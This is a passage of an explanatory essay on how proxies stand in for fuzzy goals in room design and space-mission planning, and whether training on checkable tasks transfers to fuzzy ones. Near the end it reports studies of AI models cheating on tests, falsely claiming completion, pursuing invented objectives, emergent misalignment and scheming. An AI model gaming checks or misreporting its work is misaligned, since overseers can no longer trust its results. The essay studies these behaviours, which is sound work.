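Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.17 means that the judge and the participants ordered fewer than six in ten pairs of rooms the same way, while 0.53 corresponds to about three in four. The judge was particularly lenient with another system, LayoutVLM, although 41.9% of the objects in its rooms collided. Participants gave LayoutVLM's rooms 3.2 out of 10 for realism and R3L's 7.3, while the judge gave LayoutVLM's 7.8 and R3L's 8.5.

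*SceneCritic* (2026) found a similar problem. Judging easy rooms from pictures, Google's Gemini scored one system 75 points above another, but human annotators preferred the second. The worst disagreements were about overlapping furniture, which a program can detect from the layout's coordinates. In contrast, *ScenePilot* (2026) reports that a judge model agreed closely with people on whether layouts were correct and plausible, but less closely on whether rooms had everything they needed. That comparison used average scores for only three systems, so it is weaker evidence.

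Using a program to check for collisions would avoid some of these errors, but it wouldn't make the judge's taste more reliable. None of these studies measured how well a judge predicts what a particular client will like.

### Training on rooms that people approve of

To train on human preferences, Yang and colleagues selected about 2,200 layouts that all their annotators had approved. For each one, they had their model furnish the same room and labelled its attempts as worse without asking anyone to compare them with the approved layout. As with the automatic labels in the Minecraft competition, the model may learn to recognise where a layout came from rather than why people liked it. In a second stage, they damaged good layouts, for example by pushing furniture into a wall, and trained the model to prefer the originals.

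Five annotators judged each room, and a room counted as usable if at least three considered it valid. The share of usable rooms rose from 33% to 40% after training on layouts people had approved, then to 50% after training on artificially damaged ones. The second step helped at least as much as the first, probably because many of the remaining problems were physical.

Requiring unanimous approval makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the rooms that some people love and others dislike. A system trained on the remaining rooms will probably learn to produce inoffensive ones. It is a wider question whether one model can represent conflicting tastes, but an interior designer usually has to please only one household.

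### Learning one client's taste

Individual taste strongly affects other kinds of aesthetic judgement. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) asked 95 women to rate abstract artworks and faces. Private taste accounted for 75% of their taste in the artworks and 40% in the faces. The review *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* reports that individual differences commonly explain at least half the variation in aesthetic judgements. If the same is true of rooms, even a perfect prediction of the average person's ratings would correlate with one client's ratings at no more than about 0.7 (the square root of one half).

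Clients often discover what they like only by seeing something concrete, so Noh and colleagues built PreferenceScene to learn from their reactions to drafts. It keeps a written guess about the client's taste in each of ten features of the room, such as the floor, walls and lighting. In each of three rounds, the client sees pictures of a draft, comments freely and rates their satisfaction from 1 to 10. The system then revises all ten guesses, including those about features the client didn't mention. If the client says the room feels cold, it may choose warmer wood as well as warmer lamps.

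In the main experiments, a language model played the client, with a hidden description of its taste. When the opening instruction only hinted at that taste, the first draft matched 37.5% of the hidden preferences and the final room matched 49.6%. Random guessing would match about 21%. Even when the researchers told the system every preference, its room matched only 59.4% of them, so much of the remaining gap came from difficulty building or displaying the right room.

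Feedback can also mislead the system. When the simulated client misstated a preference in the first round, the next draft was 30 to 59 percentage points less likely to get that feature right. By the final room, the difference was 11 to 20 points. The system can also misread silence. In one case, the client said nothing about walls that were already the right colour, and the system repainted them white.

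A simulated client of this kind has complete, fixed tastes from the start, so it can't show whether people discover their preferences by seeing drafts. A small test with ten real users comes closer to showing this. One participant asked for a cosy bedroom with a wide bed, a mood lamp and wooden furniture. After seeing a draft, they also asked for dark brown bedding and a plush toy, and pointed out that furniture was blocking the wardrobe.

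However, progress was slow. Each participant designed two rooms. Average satisfaction rose from 5.2 in the first round to 5.5 in the second and 5.8 in the third. Of 40 new drafts, participants rated 14 better than the previous draft, 23 about the same and 3 worse. The test had no comparison group, so some of the rise may have come from participants enjoying being consulted.

### What pictures leave out

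In all these studies, people judged rooms on a screen. Yu and colleagues used still images, partly because repeated videos tired the viewers. A picture can show that a room looks crowded, but not that the lamp glares on the television in the evening, that voices carry into the nursery, or that nobody sits in the reading corner.

A developer could learn about such problems by asking clients six months later what they had moved, replaced or stopped using. The answers would arrive late and need careful interpretation, since a client may move a chair because the design was wrong or because she has bought a piano.

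## How are proxies chosen for planning a space mission?

Planners can calculate far more about a space mission than about a living room. They can test engineering choices against physics, but they have to build proxies for priorities, because no calculation can settle which science to do, how much risk to accept or whose priorities count.

### The engineering layer

The main limit on a route is delta-v, the total change in velocity that the engines have to produce. If a spacecraft has starting mass *m* and its exhaust leaves at speed *v*, then

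propellant needed = *m* × (1 − exp(−Δ*v* / *v*))

A 3,000 kg spacecraft with an electric engine whose exhaust leaves at 39.2 km/s needs about 675 kg of propellant for a delta-v of 10 km/s.

Energy and peak power also limit what a rover can do. A long drive can leave too little energy for a later measurement, and peak power limits which devices can run at the same time. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) describes a tool that helps people plan the days of NASA's Perseverance rover. If an activity doesn't fit, the tool lists what uses the most energy, and the science planners decide which constraints to change.

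A spacecraft also needs time on an antenna to send its data to Earth. *AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of planning tests for AI systems, includes one-week scheduling problems with about 300 requests for antenna time and about 3,000 periods in which contact is possible.

Good plans can be very hard to find even when a program can score them exactly. In the Global Trajectory Optimisation Competition (GTOC), held every few years since the mid-2000s, teams of engineers and mathematicians get about four weeks to solve one problem. For the twelfth contest, in 2023, they planned a fleet of ships to mine asteroids over 15 years, choosing from 60,000 targets. del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, give the score as

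*J* = Σ *B*ᵢ*M*ᵢ

Here *M*ᵢ is the mass in kilograms that a team brings back from asteroid *i*. The bonus *B*ᵢ starts at 1 and falls as all the teams together mine more of that asteroid. Equipment on an asteroid extracts at most 10 kg a year. A team may launch up to 2 × exp(0.004 × *A*) ships, with a maximum of 100, where *A* is the average kilograms per ship.

A team that averages 500 kg per ship gets 14 ships and about 7,000 kg in total, while a team that averages 725 kg gets 36 ships and about 26,000 kg. According to the European Space Agency's page *GTOC 12*, the winning team from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory found a solution just after the contest that averaged almost 725 kg.

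The next contest, ESA's *GTOC 13*, gave scientific value an exact score. It describes a 200-year voyage by solar sail around the planets of Altaira, a fictional star. *Exoplanetary Tour Design with Solar Sails* (2026) uses a formula in which a flyby earns points according to the weight of its target, less penalties that depend on the flyby's speed and a seasonal factor. The organisers could score scientific value because they had decided beforehand what each target was worth, whereas real planners have no such list.

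### From a question to an instrument

NASA requires every mission proposal to include a science traceability matrix, a table that connects broad scientific goals to the hardware. *The Science Traceability Matrix* (Feldman, 2019), a JPL workshop talk, describes the table's eight columns. They start with a NASA goal and a specific objective, continue with the property to be measured and the signal that reveals it, and end with the requirements for the instrument and the mission.

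One of her examples is the heat measurement planned for InSight, a Mars lander:

1. The objective is to find out which hypothesis about heat inside Mars is right.
2. That requires the heat flow at one place on the surface, to within 10%.
3. That in turn requires the temperature gradient and the thermal conductivity of the ground to a depth of 3 metres, each to within 7%.

Heat flow is the product of the gradient and the conductivity, so independent errors of 7% in each combine to √(7² + 7²), or about 9.9%. A reviewer can check this calculation and ask whether 10% accuracy is enough to tell the hypotheses apart. The matrix doesn't show whether the answer is worth a mission to Mars, so proposers quote NASA and national documents that call the goal important.

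Scientists who want to explore find the format awkward. According to Feldman, they complain that they can't quantify what they will find if they don't know what is there. A proxy built from testable predictions will probably undervalue an instrument valued mainly because it might find something nobody predicted. NASA still insists on the format because engineers who have to cut something need to know what science would be lost. In one debriefing, it told a team that its science requirements were too vague to guide the mission's development, which it considered a major risk.

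### Putting numbers on national priorities

Many of the documents that proposers quote are decadal surveys, which are produced for each field about once every ten years. For each survey, a committee convened by the US National Academies consults researchers in the field and sets out its most important questions. One question in the 2011 planetary science survey, since replaced by a newer one, was whether organisms live elsewhere in the solar system today.

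In *Titan Science Return Quantification*, Weisbin and Lincoln used that survey to compare 12 possible missions to Saturn's moon Titan. A team of scientists and engineers estimated how much each link in the traceability matrix contributes to the next. One subgoal was to understand how material moves between Titan's interior and its atmosphere. The team judged that finding out whether Titan has a certain form of neon would achieve 10% of this subgoal, and that the planned observation would settle half of the neon question. The observation is therefore worth 5% of the subgoal. The contributions of the six objectives published for this subgoal add up to 40.5%.

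The team also estimated what could go wrong. For instance, a 10% chance of losing 20% of an observation's value reduces its expected value by 2%. One lander was the baseline, with a score of 100. Two other landers scored 137 and 127, an orbiter scored 106, and the remaining eight concepts scored between 20 and 56.

These scores depend on estimates, and Weisbin and Lincoln acknowledge that the method is still partly subjective and that a different set of goals might change the result. They left out cost, and they don't report whether a second team would have chosen similar percentages. A good deal of disagreement about the estimates would not change the order of the scores of 106 and 56, but it might reverse the order of 137 and 127.

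Someone has to decide separately how much risk is acceptable. The Titan study treated risk neutrally, so a safe mission and a gamble with the same average return counted equally. Its formulas could instead reward or penalise gambles, but someone would have to choose by how much.

### Asking people what they value

Planners can interview the people a mission is for instead of starting from national documents. *Multi-Attribute Tradespace Exploration as Front End for Effective Space System Design* (Ross, Hastings and colleagues, 2004) describes a method from MIT for doing this. The interviewer agrees with each person on a few measurable attributes, then finds out how much they value different levels of each attribute.

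The questions take the form of gambles. For example, a mission might supply anything from 0 to 132 months of data. A scientist says that a 50% chance of 60 months appeals to her as much as a 35% chance of 132 months, with no data if she loses either gamble. If 132 months has a utility of 1 and no data has a utility of 0, then 60 months has a utility of 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7. Ross and colleagues found that people have trouble thinking in probabilities, and call this a major limitation.

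The usual way to combine the utilities is a weighted sum. This assumes that improving one attribute is worth the same whatever the others are, which is often false. Years of data from the wrong altitude may be nearly useless. For two attributes that interact, the formula becomes

*U* = *k*₁*U*₁ + *k*₂*U*₂ + *K* *k*₁*k*₂*U*₁*U*₂

If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are both 0.4, *K* has to be 1.25 for a perfect design to score 1. Raising one attribute from its worst level to its best then adds 0.4 to the score if the other is at its worst, and 0.6 if the other is at its best.

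In 2002, an MIT class tried the method on X-TOS, a satellite for measuring the density of the upper atmosphere. A program calculated the cost and utility of 50,488 designs. Engineers usually treat low mass as a proxy for a good design, but here heavier satellites tended to be more useful because they could stay longer where the drag was high.

When the user, a scientist at a US Air Force laboratory, saw the chosen design, he realised that the interview had misrepresented how much he cared about the mission's lifetime. The class interviewed him again and recalculated, and three designs that had seemed almost equally good now clearly differed. Some of his preferences emerged only when he had a concrete design to react to. Ross and colleagues leave the final choice to the people interviewed, because the utility function captures only their main preferences.

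### An orbiter or a flyby?

Suppose an agency can afford either an orbiter, which would study a planet for years, or a flyby, which would pass it once. Each gets a score from 0 to 1 on science, cost and risk, with higher scores for cheaper and safer missions.

| Mission | Science | Cost | Risk | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbiter | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | **0.72** | 0.63 |
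| Flyby | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.64 | **0.71** |

Everyone can agree on all six scores and still disagree about which mission to fly. If science gets more than half the weight and cost and risk split the rest equally, the orbiter gets the highest total score. Planners can't learn the right weight for science from better simulations or from experience, because the mission flies once and its results arrive years after the decision.

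The weights also depend on the range of each scale. Suppose the cost score falls steadily from 1 at $1 billion to 0 at $3 billion, so the orbiter costs $2.2 billion and the flyby $1.2 billion. If the score reached 0 at $6 billion instead, the orbiter would score 0.76 on cost and the flyby 0.96. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the orbiter would now win by 0.74 to 0.73, though neither mission has changed. A careful interviewer would ask for the weights again after changing the scale, because the cost weight now covers a range of $5 billion instead of $2 billion.

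Suppose the weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 belong to a planetary scientist, and an official who controls the budget has weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Averaging their weights gives both missions a score of 0.675. Ross and colleagues hold that no single metric can combine the preferences of several decision makers. They keep a separate utility function for each person and discard any design if another scores higher for everyone. That rule eliminates neither mission here, so the choice must be settled by negotiation and politics. The X-TOS class avoided this problem because its teachers told it to consider only the user.

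### A scheduler that runs on Mars

AI systems have so far contributed to missions mostly in the engineering layer. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) reports that Perseverance has used a program called the Onboard Planner in its primary operations since 5 October 2023. Before then, operators fixed the rover's schedule in advance, using cautious estimates of the resources each activity would need. The planner can reschedule when an activity fails, finishes early or runs late, or when the available energy changes.

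*Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) explains that the rover's planner schedules activities in order of priority and never goes back to remove one. Suppose 100 units of energy are left. The top activity needs 60, and two others need 50 each. The planner schedules the top activity and leaves out the other two, even if scientists would have preferred that pair. The order of priority is therefore a proxy for what the scientists want, and the planner cannot check whether it matches their preferences.

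*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the planner had run for more than 700 Martian days and carried out over 12,000 activities that scientists and engineers had requested. Before the planner entered service, *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* forecast that it could cut energy use by up to 20% and finish some science campaigns in 25% fewer days.

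Another of the rover's programs, AEGIS, comes closer to the priorities layer. It examines wide-angle images and picks targets for SuperCam, an instrument that analyses the chemistry and minerals of rocks. Picking targets is a small scientific choice within a mission whose purpose and instruments people had already decided.

### Two drives planned with a language model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes drafted by Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) says the model analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced waypoints, the points where the rover begins new instructions. Human drivers normally choose these waypoints.

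Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving. Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its draft, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The engineers then tested the commands in a simulation of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables to predict its position and find hazards.

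Human drivers also changed the plan. Ground-level photographs, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers split that part of the route into shorter segments. JPL says the route was made "without the input of human route planners", which describes Claude's draft more accurately than the commands sent to Mars.

The demonstration concerns the engineering layer, and neither account describes Claude deciding where the rover should go or what was worth studying. Two successful drives are too few to show how often such plans would fail, and neither account compares them with routes that human drivers planned over the same ground. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result, reports the engineers' estimate that the method will halve planning time, but JPL's release doesn't give that figure.

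### Language models on planning benchmarks

Del Campo and colleagues used the asteroid-mining contest to test language models. They connected an AI agent to the official program that checks solutions, which could give every attempt an exact score. No attempt passed the check or earned a point. The models mixed up kilometres and metres, introduced new bugs while fixing old ones, and repeatedly added a blank line that crashed the checking program.

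An exact score can't distinguish between models that all get zero, so the researchers used a fuzzier proxy instead. Experts who had worked on the contest wrote 26 yes-or-no criteria for a good strategy, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro applied them. Average scores rose from 9.3 for GPT-4 Turbo to 21.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Different judges gave the same plans different marks. Gemini 3 Pro gave GPT-5's plans 19.75 on average, while GPT-5 gave them 10.75. Two of the four judges ranked o3's plans first, and the other two ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro's first. The researchers compared the judge with itself and with other models, but not with human graders. The rubric scores suggest that newer models understood the contest better, but a high score didn't mean that a model could produce a working plan. The strategy the rubric measured was for bringing back more kilograms, a goal the organisers had chosen.

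Agents built on newer models did much better on the smaller problems in *AstroAgentBench*. Each agent had two hours per problem and could usually test its plan with a checking program as it worked. The best agent had a higher average score than the best specialised solver in four of the seven kinds of task, including antenna scheduling (69 to 62 out of 100). The solvers scored much higher at covering a region with satellite images (86 to 73) and at taking pairs of images for three-dimensional views (96 to 69). With only five test problems of each kind, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

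Wang and colleagues also found agents pursuing the wrong goal on tasks with an exact score. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes optimised its own invented version of the image-pair task, which they call a "hallucinated objective". Other runs stopped as soon as they had a feasible plan. Of 175 runs, 9.1% ended with a valid but useless plan, such as a relay network that served no one.

*OrbitTAMP* (2026) tests the step between the two layers. A language model turns an operator's command into a specification for a spacecraft rendezvous, and other programs then plan the trajectory. Small models got most of the individual details right, even when the complete specification contained an error. A single error can make the whole specification wrong, and the planning programs could then find an excellent trajectory for a mission the operator didn't request.

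## Does training on checkable tasks carry over to fuzzy ones?

If practising on mathematics and code also made a system a better mission planner, developers would need far fewer proxies for fuzzy goals. Researchers call this generalisation or transfer, and disagree about how much to expect. The evidence is thin because most transfer experiments test the trained model only on tasks that a program can score.

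### Optimists and sceptics

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects a lot of transfer. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei compares reinforcement learning with early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of web pages and picked up abilities nobody had trained it for, such as continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, though not very well. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

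He says developers already see "substantial generalization" from tasks that can be verified to tasks that can't. His remaining doubt is about planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel, or making a discovery as fundamental as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He is almost certain that AI systems will learn these too, but if he is wrong, he expects this to be the reason.

Patel objected that companies wouldn't need to build practice environments for individual programs such as Slack if models generalised so well. Amodei replied that companies use many environments for breadth, as they did with web pages, rather than to teach every skill separately.

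The analogy has a gap, because a collection of checkable tasks, however broad, leaves out the tasks that nobody can check. GPT-2's training data included plenty of fuzzy material, since a trainer can score next-word prediction on any text, including novels and conversations. Amodei doesn't claim that verifiers alone will be enough, and his list of useful rewards also includes subjective ones such as human preferences. He gave no figures for the generalisation he described, and his company would benefit if he were right.

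Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025), a post on LessWrong, makes the opposite prediction. Ruthenis expected reinforcement learning to make language models reliable at particular tasks, with no meaningful gains where checking is hard. He pictures a model's abilities as scattered clusters, each made up of a problem whose solution appeared in the training data and close variants of that problem. On this view, a model can succeed at one task and fail at a very similar one, even if anyone who can do the first can also do the second.

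Ruthenis made one exception, writing that if AI systems solved mathematics, his other predictions might fail too. That exception matters more now because QbitAI (September 2026), in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!", reported that the research group Epoch AI had declared the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark saturated. This doesn't refute Ruthenis, who mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath and didn't define what would count as solving mathematics.

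The researcher Gavin Leech was less definite in *AI in 2025* (2025). He found that models had improved mainly at things developers had explicitly optimised, such as coding and vision. He considered it unclear, even after two years of attempts, whether training with a verifier helps on tasks without one. In the discussion below the review, he guessed that models improve less than 10% as much on unverified tasks as on verified ones.

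In reply, Jacob Pfau, who later co-wrote the AI Security Institute's paper on automated alignment, guessed that getting better at a hard-to-check task takes 3 to 10 times as many samples when training on a similar checkable task as when training on that task directly. His example was training on olympiad problems to get better at judging which of two proofs is clearer.

The two guesses sound alike but can imply very different results. Suppose that 10,000 direct examples raise a model's score by 20 points, and that 10,000 indirect examples are as effective as 1,000 direct ones. If gains are proportional to the number of examples, the indirect training adds 2 points. If the score instead rises by 5 points with every tenfold increase in examples, the indirect training adds 15. Amodei says that scores in reinforcement learning do tend to rise with the logarithm of training time.

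Even with a tenfold penalty, training on checkable tasks could be cheaper, since a program can check attempts for very little money and an expert review in *GDPval* cost $86. A ceiling would be much worse, because if olympiad practice could never teach a model to judge clarity beyond a certain level, adding more problems wouldn't help. Pfau warns that the multiplier wouldn't stay constant in a narrow subject, because of diminishing returns, and that some areas probably need their own training.

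In *Alignment is not solved*, published a month before Amodei's interview, Leike writes that his team at Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite concentrating on them for much of 2025. He doesn't know why, but guesses that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has labels don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that improve reasoning don't help. For instance, someone choosing the kinder of two replies may not choose better after an hour's thought. If he is right, the result is little evidence about fuzzy tasks that do benefit from careful thought, such as planning a mission.

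Leike and Amodei could both be right, if skill carries over to easier fuzzy tasks but not to hard ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz comes close to this view in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, where he argues that Amodei is mostly right but that models often do worse outside the tasks they were trained on.

### What a model learns from mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 open reasoning models. Most that did well at mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other subjects. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried over more of their gains than those trained to imitate written solutions, but the models also differed in size, data and design.

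The researchers therefore trained copies of the model Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, rewarded for correct final answers. Others imitated correct solutions written by a larger model. The table shows the imitation-trained copy that did best in mathematics.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
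|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (average of four tests) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning (average of the four tests below) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |
| CoQA: questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO: common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval: precise instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval: invented information | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

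(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved the average in all three groups, while imitation more than halved the average on the non-reasoning tests. To summarise this, Huan and colleagues define a transferability index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

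For reinforcement learning and the non-reasoning tests, the index is 29, well above Leech's guess of under 10%. Nearly nine-tenths of it comes from CoQA, where the starting score was so low that an 18-point rise counts as a gain of 182%. The model may just have learned to give answers in the expected form. On the other three tests it gained four points on average, and less than one point on following precise instructions.

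Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the probabilities of the model's words far more than reinforcement learning did, which may explain why it did so much damage. This makes sense because reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives, while imitation pushes it towards another model's wording. They also argue that imitation disturbs a model's internal representations more, but this explanation fits the non-reasoning tests poorly. On those tests, the representations shifted by almost the same amount in both copies (36.9 for reinforcement learning and 38.2 for imitation), yet one copy scored more than twice as high as the other.

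Pfau separates two questions: how well reinforcement learning generalises at all, and whether there is a particular barrier between easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tasks. Huan and colleagues give an encouraging answer to the first, but they can't answer the second because all twelve of their tests, including those labelled "non-reasoning", have answers that can be marked automatically.

### Learning from poor rewards

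If rewards for fuzzy tasks will inevitably be scarce or unreliable, it matters how good a reward must be for a model to learn something general from it. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models on rewards they had deliberately made worse.

With the training set cut to eight problems, a Qwen model specialised in mathematics gained 29.7 points on a mathematics test and 10.5 on a science test, while a Llama model gained 10.8 and 3.9. A larger Qwen model gained 21 points in mathematics even though its eight training problems were puzzles about graphs.

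Next, the researchers replaced some of the correct labels with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science when 70% of the labels were wrong. Once half the labels were wrong, Llama models did noticeably worse, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which are rare in the text that language models learn from.

Finally, they removed the answer key and based the reward on each model's own outputs. Rewarding answers that matched the majority of the model's attempts helped only the Qwen models specialised in mathematics. Another Qwen model improved at science for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it learned to earn the reward by converging on a single answer. Rewarding certainty led to collapse in every setting.

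Rahman and colleagues trace these differences to whether a model's reasoning supports its answers. In mathematics, the Llama model often reached the correct answer through steps that didn't justify it, which suggests it was memorising. The researchers then trained a basic Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and then on about 43,500 problems with written-out reasoning. After this training, it learned from all three kinds of poor reward. The same problems mostly didn't help without the written-out reasoning.

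On this evidence, reinforcement learning depends heavily on what a model has already learned. Leech mentions a stronger theory, that reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities easier to draw out. Either way, training on checkable tasks would probably carry over better to conversation, which is common on the internet, than to planning a kind of space mission that nobody has flown. That is a guess, since Rahman and colleagues, too, tested only checkable tasks.

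The model's tolerance for wrong labels also may not extend to errors from biased judges. The false answers in the experiment had no common pattern across problems, so the model couldn't learn a general rule from them. Judges who prefer confident answers make the same kind of mistake every time, and a model can learn to exploit it.

### Weak teachers and strong students

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when a teacher knows less than its student, as people would if they had to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They trained a strong model on labels written by a weaker one and checked whether the student did better than its teacher. Their measure was performance gap recovered, or PGR:

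PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60, the student 72 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so PGR is 60%. The students usually outperformed their teachers, but they recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer than on standard language tests.

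PGR turns part of a fuzzy research problem into a number, so researchers can automate the search for better methods. In 2026, Wen and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents do this search. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), several agents in that project worked in parallel to improve how a strong model learns from a weak one, and reportedly did better than a limited human comparison. Leike cites metrics such as PGR as one reason automated alignment research may not have to wait for progress on hard fuzzy tasks.

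But researchers need correct labels to calculate the ceiling, so they can measure PGR only on tasks that somebody can already mark. They still have to judge whether a method that works on those tasks would work on one where nobody knows the answers. People chose PGR, but Bowkis and colleagues worry that future agents may propose their own metrics, and that a hidden flaw in one would affect all the research that optimised against it.

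### Cheating can carry over too

Unwanted habits can also carry over. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on checkable tasks also misbehaved outside those tasks. *AI in 2025* describes a related effect called emergent misalignment, in which brief further training on narrow data makes a model behave badly in general. Leech regards this link between kinds of bad behaviour as the year's great safety discovery, and on balance as good news, because developers may be able to reverse them all at once. As a possible example, he cites a model that learned to be honest about silly errors and also became honest about hidden objectives.

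Models often get the chance to learn such habits. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own evaluations on impossible coding tasks, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. A verifier that rewards such behaviour could therefore do harm far beyond programming.

These findings are evidence that the effects of training can spread well beyond the training tasks, but they don't show that skill spreads as well as habits do. Admitting that a program failed its tests takes much the same habit as admitting that a mission plan is risky, but writing the program and planning the mission require different knowledge.

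### Measuring fuzzy work without a score

Someone has to judge a model's fuzzy work to find out whether the model has improved. In *GDPval*, one of the more careful attempts at this, Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals compare unlabelled work from their own occupation, some by people and some by AI models. In October 2025, the best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional 47.6% of the time, though newer models have appeared since.

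The comparisons weren't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The tasks also came with full instructions, whereas professionals often have to work out what a client needs.

A high win rate shows that a model does good work, but not how it learned to. It may write a good report because practising mathematics taught it to plan, or because thousands of people graded its earlier reports. Outsiders can't usually tell, since companies rarely publish their training tasks. Leech makes this complaint about Pokémon, because some people cite Claude's improvement at the game as evidence of transfer. According to Claude's public game stream, the model never trained on any Pokémon game. Even so, progress through a game is easy to check, so this would be transfer to a new task but not to a fuzzy one.

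Using judge models makes the comparisons cheaper but adds another source of error. The automatic grader that Patwardhan and colleagues built agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to grade *GDPval* tasks. In a consistency check, three judge models agreed with one another between 72.3% and 77.2% of the time. This higher agreement doesn't show that the models judge better than experts, because they may make the same mistakes as one another.

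Programming allows another kind of comparison, because the same piece of work has a checkable part and a fuzzy part. In 2025, METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, checked whether an AI agent's code passed automatic tests and whether the software project could use it. Code that passed the tests was not necessarily usable. If the share of usable code rises along with the share that passes, that would be some evidence of transfer, provided the developer hasn't also trained the model on reviewers' opinions.

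### Two research papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on whole research projects. They found two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, gave an agent the question behind each paper without the findings, and asked original authors to review what it produced. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles what a model learned from. They chose this method over submitting the agents' papers to a conference, as others have done, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the ones that get in.

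The agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of access to the model, graphics processors for experiments and full use of the internet. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed every technical problem except one bug in the software that ran them. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. Ruthenis had also doubted that language models could stay on track through long, complex projects, so the engineering result is evidence against his view.

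The research itself was poor. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the authors gave the papers 2 and 1. Both agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One had set aside 42 hours for open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both spent less than half of the money available for the model, even though neither thought its paper was good enough.

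The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human authors. But the reviewers listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such reviewers might eventually supply a reward for training. So far, nobody knows whether they can recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

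Some of the failures didn't involve judgement. Both papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, which a program could have checked, and the agents ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore. The agents may therefore have lacked experience of long projects as well as research judgement. Unlike the models in Greenblatt's account, the agents didn't hide or misrepresent results. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

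The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. When the researchers repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared. They plan to test newer models on more papers. For now, the results fit the view that engineering skill has advanced further than research judgement, but they can't show how much of either came from transfer.

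### Good writing may not be evidence of transfer

Models already do some fuzzy tasks well, such as writing. Responding to Amodei, Bowkis and colleagues argue that direct training explains models' improvement at writing better than transfer from mathematics and code does. People can judge writing reliably, so developers can train models on it using human feedback or the models' own criticism. This explanation wouldn't apply to hard-to-supervise tasks, where human feedback is misleading.

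They don't report an experiment that separates the two explanations, and both could be partly true. But their argument implies that a model's success at writing is poor evidence that it will succeed at a task on which people can't give it useful feedback, even though that inference is common.

Bowkis and colleagues focus mainly on alignment research, which contains many tasks of this kind. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI agents helps to estimate how likely the next generation is to be scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a goal. Making this estimate requires judging how much artificial test results reveal about real-world behaviour, then combining many such results.

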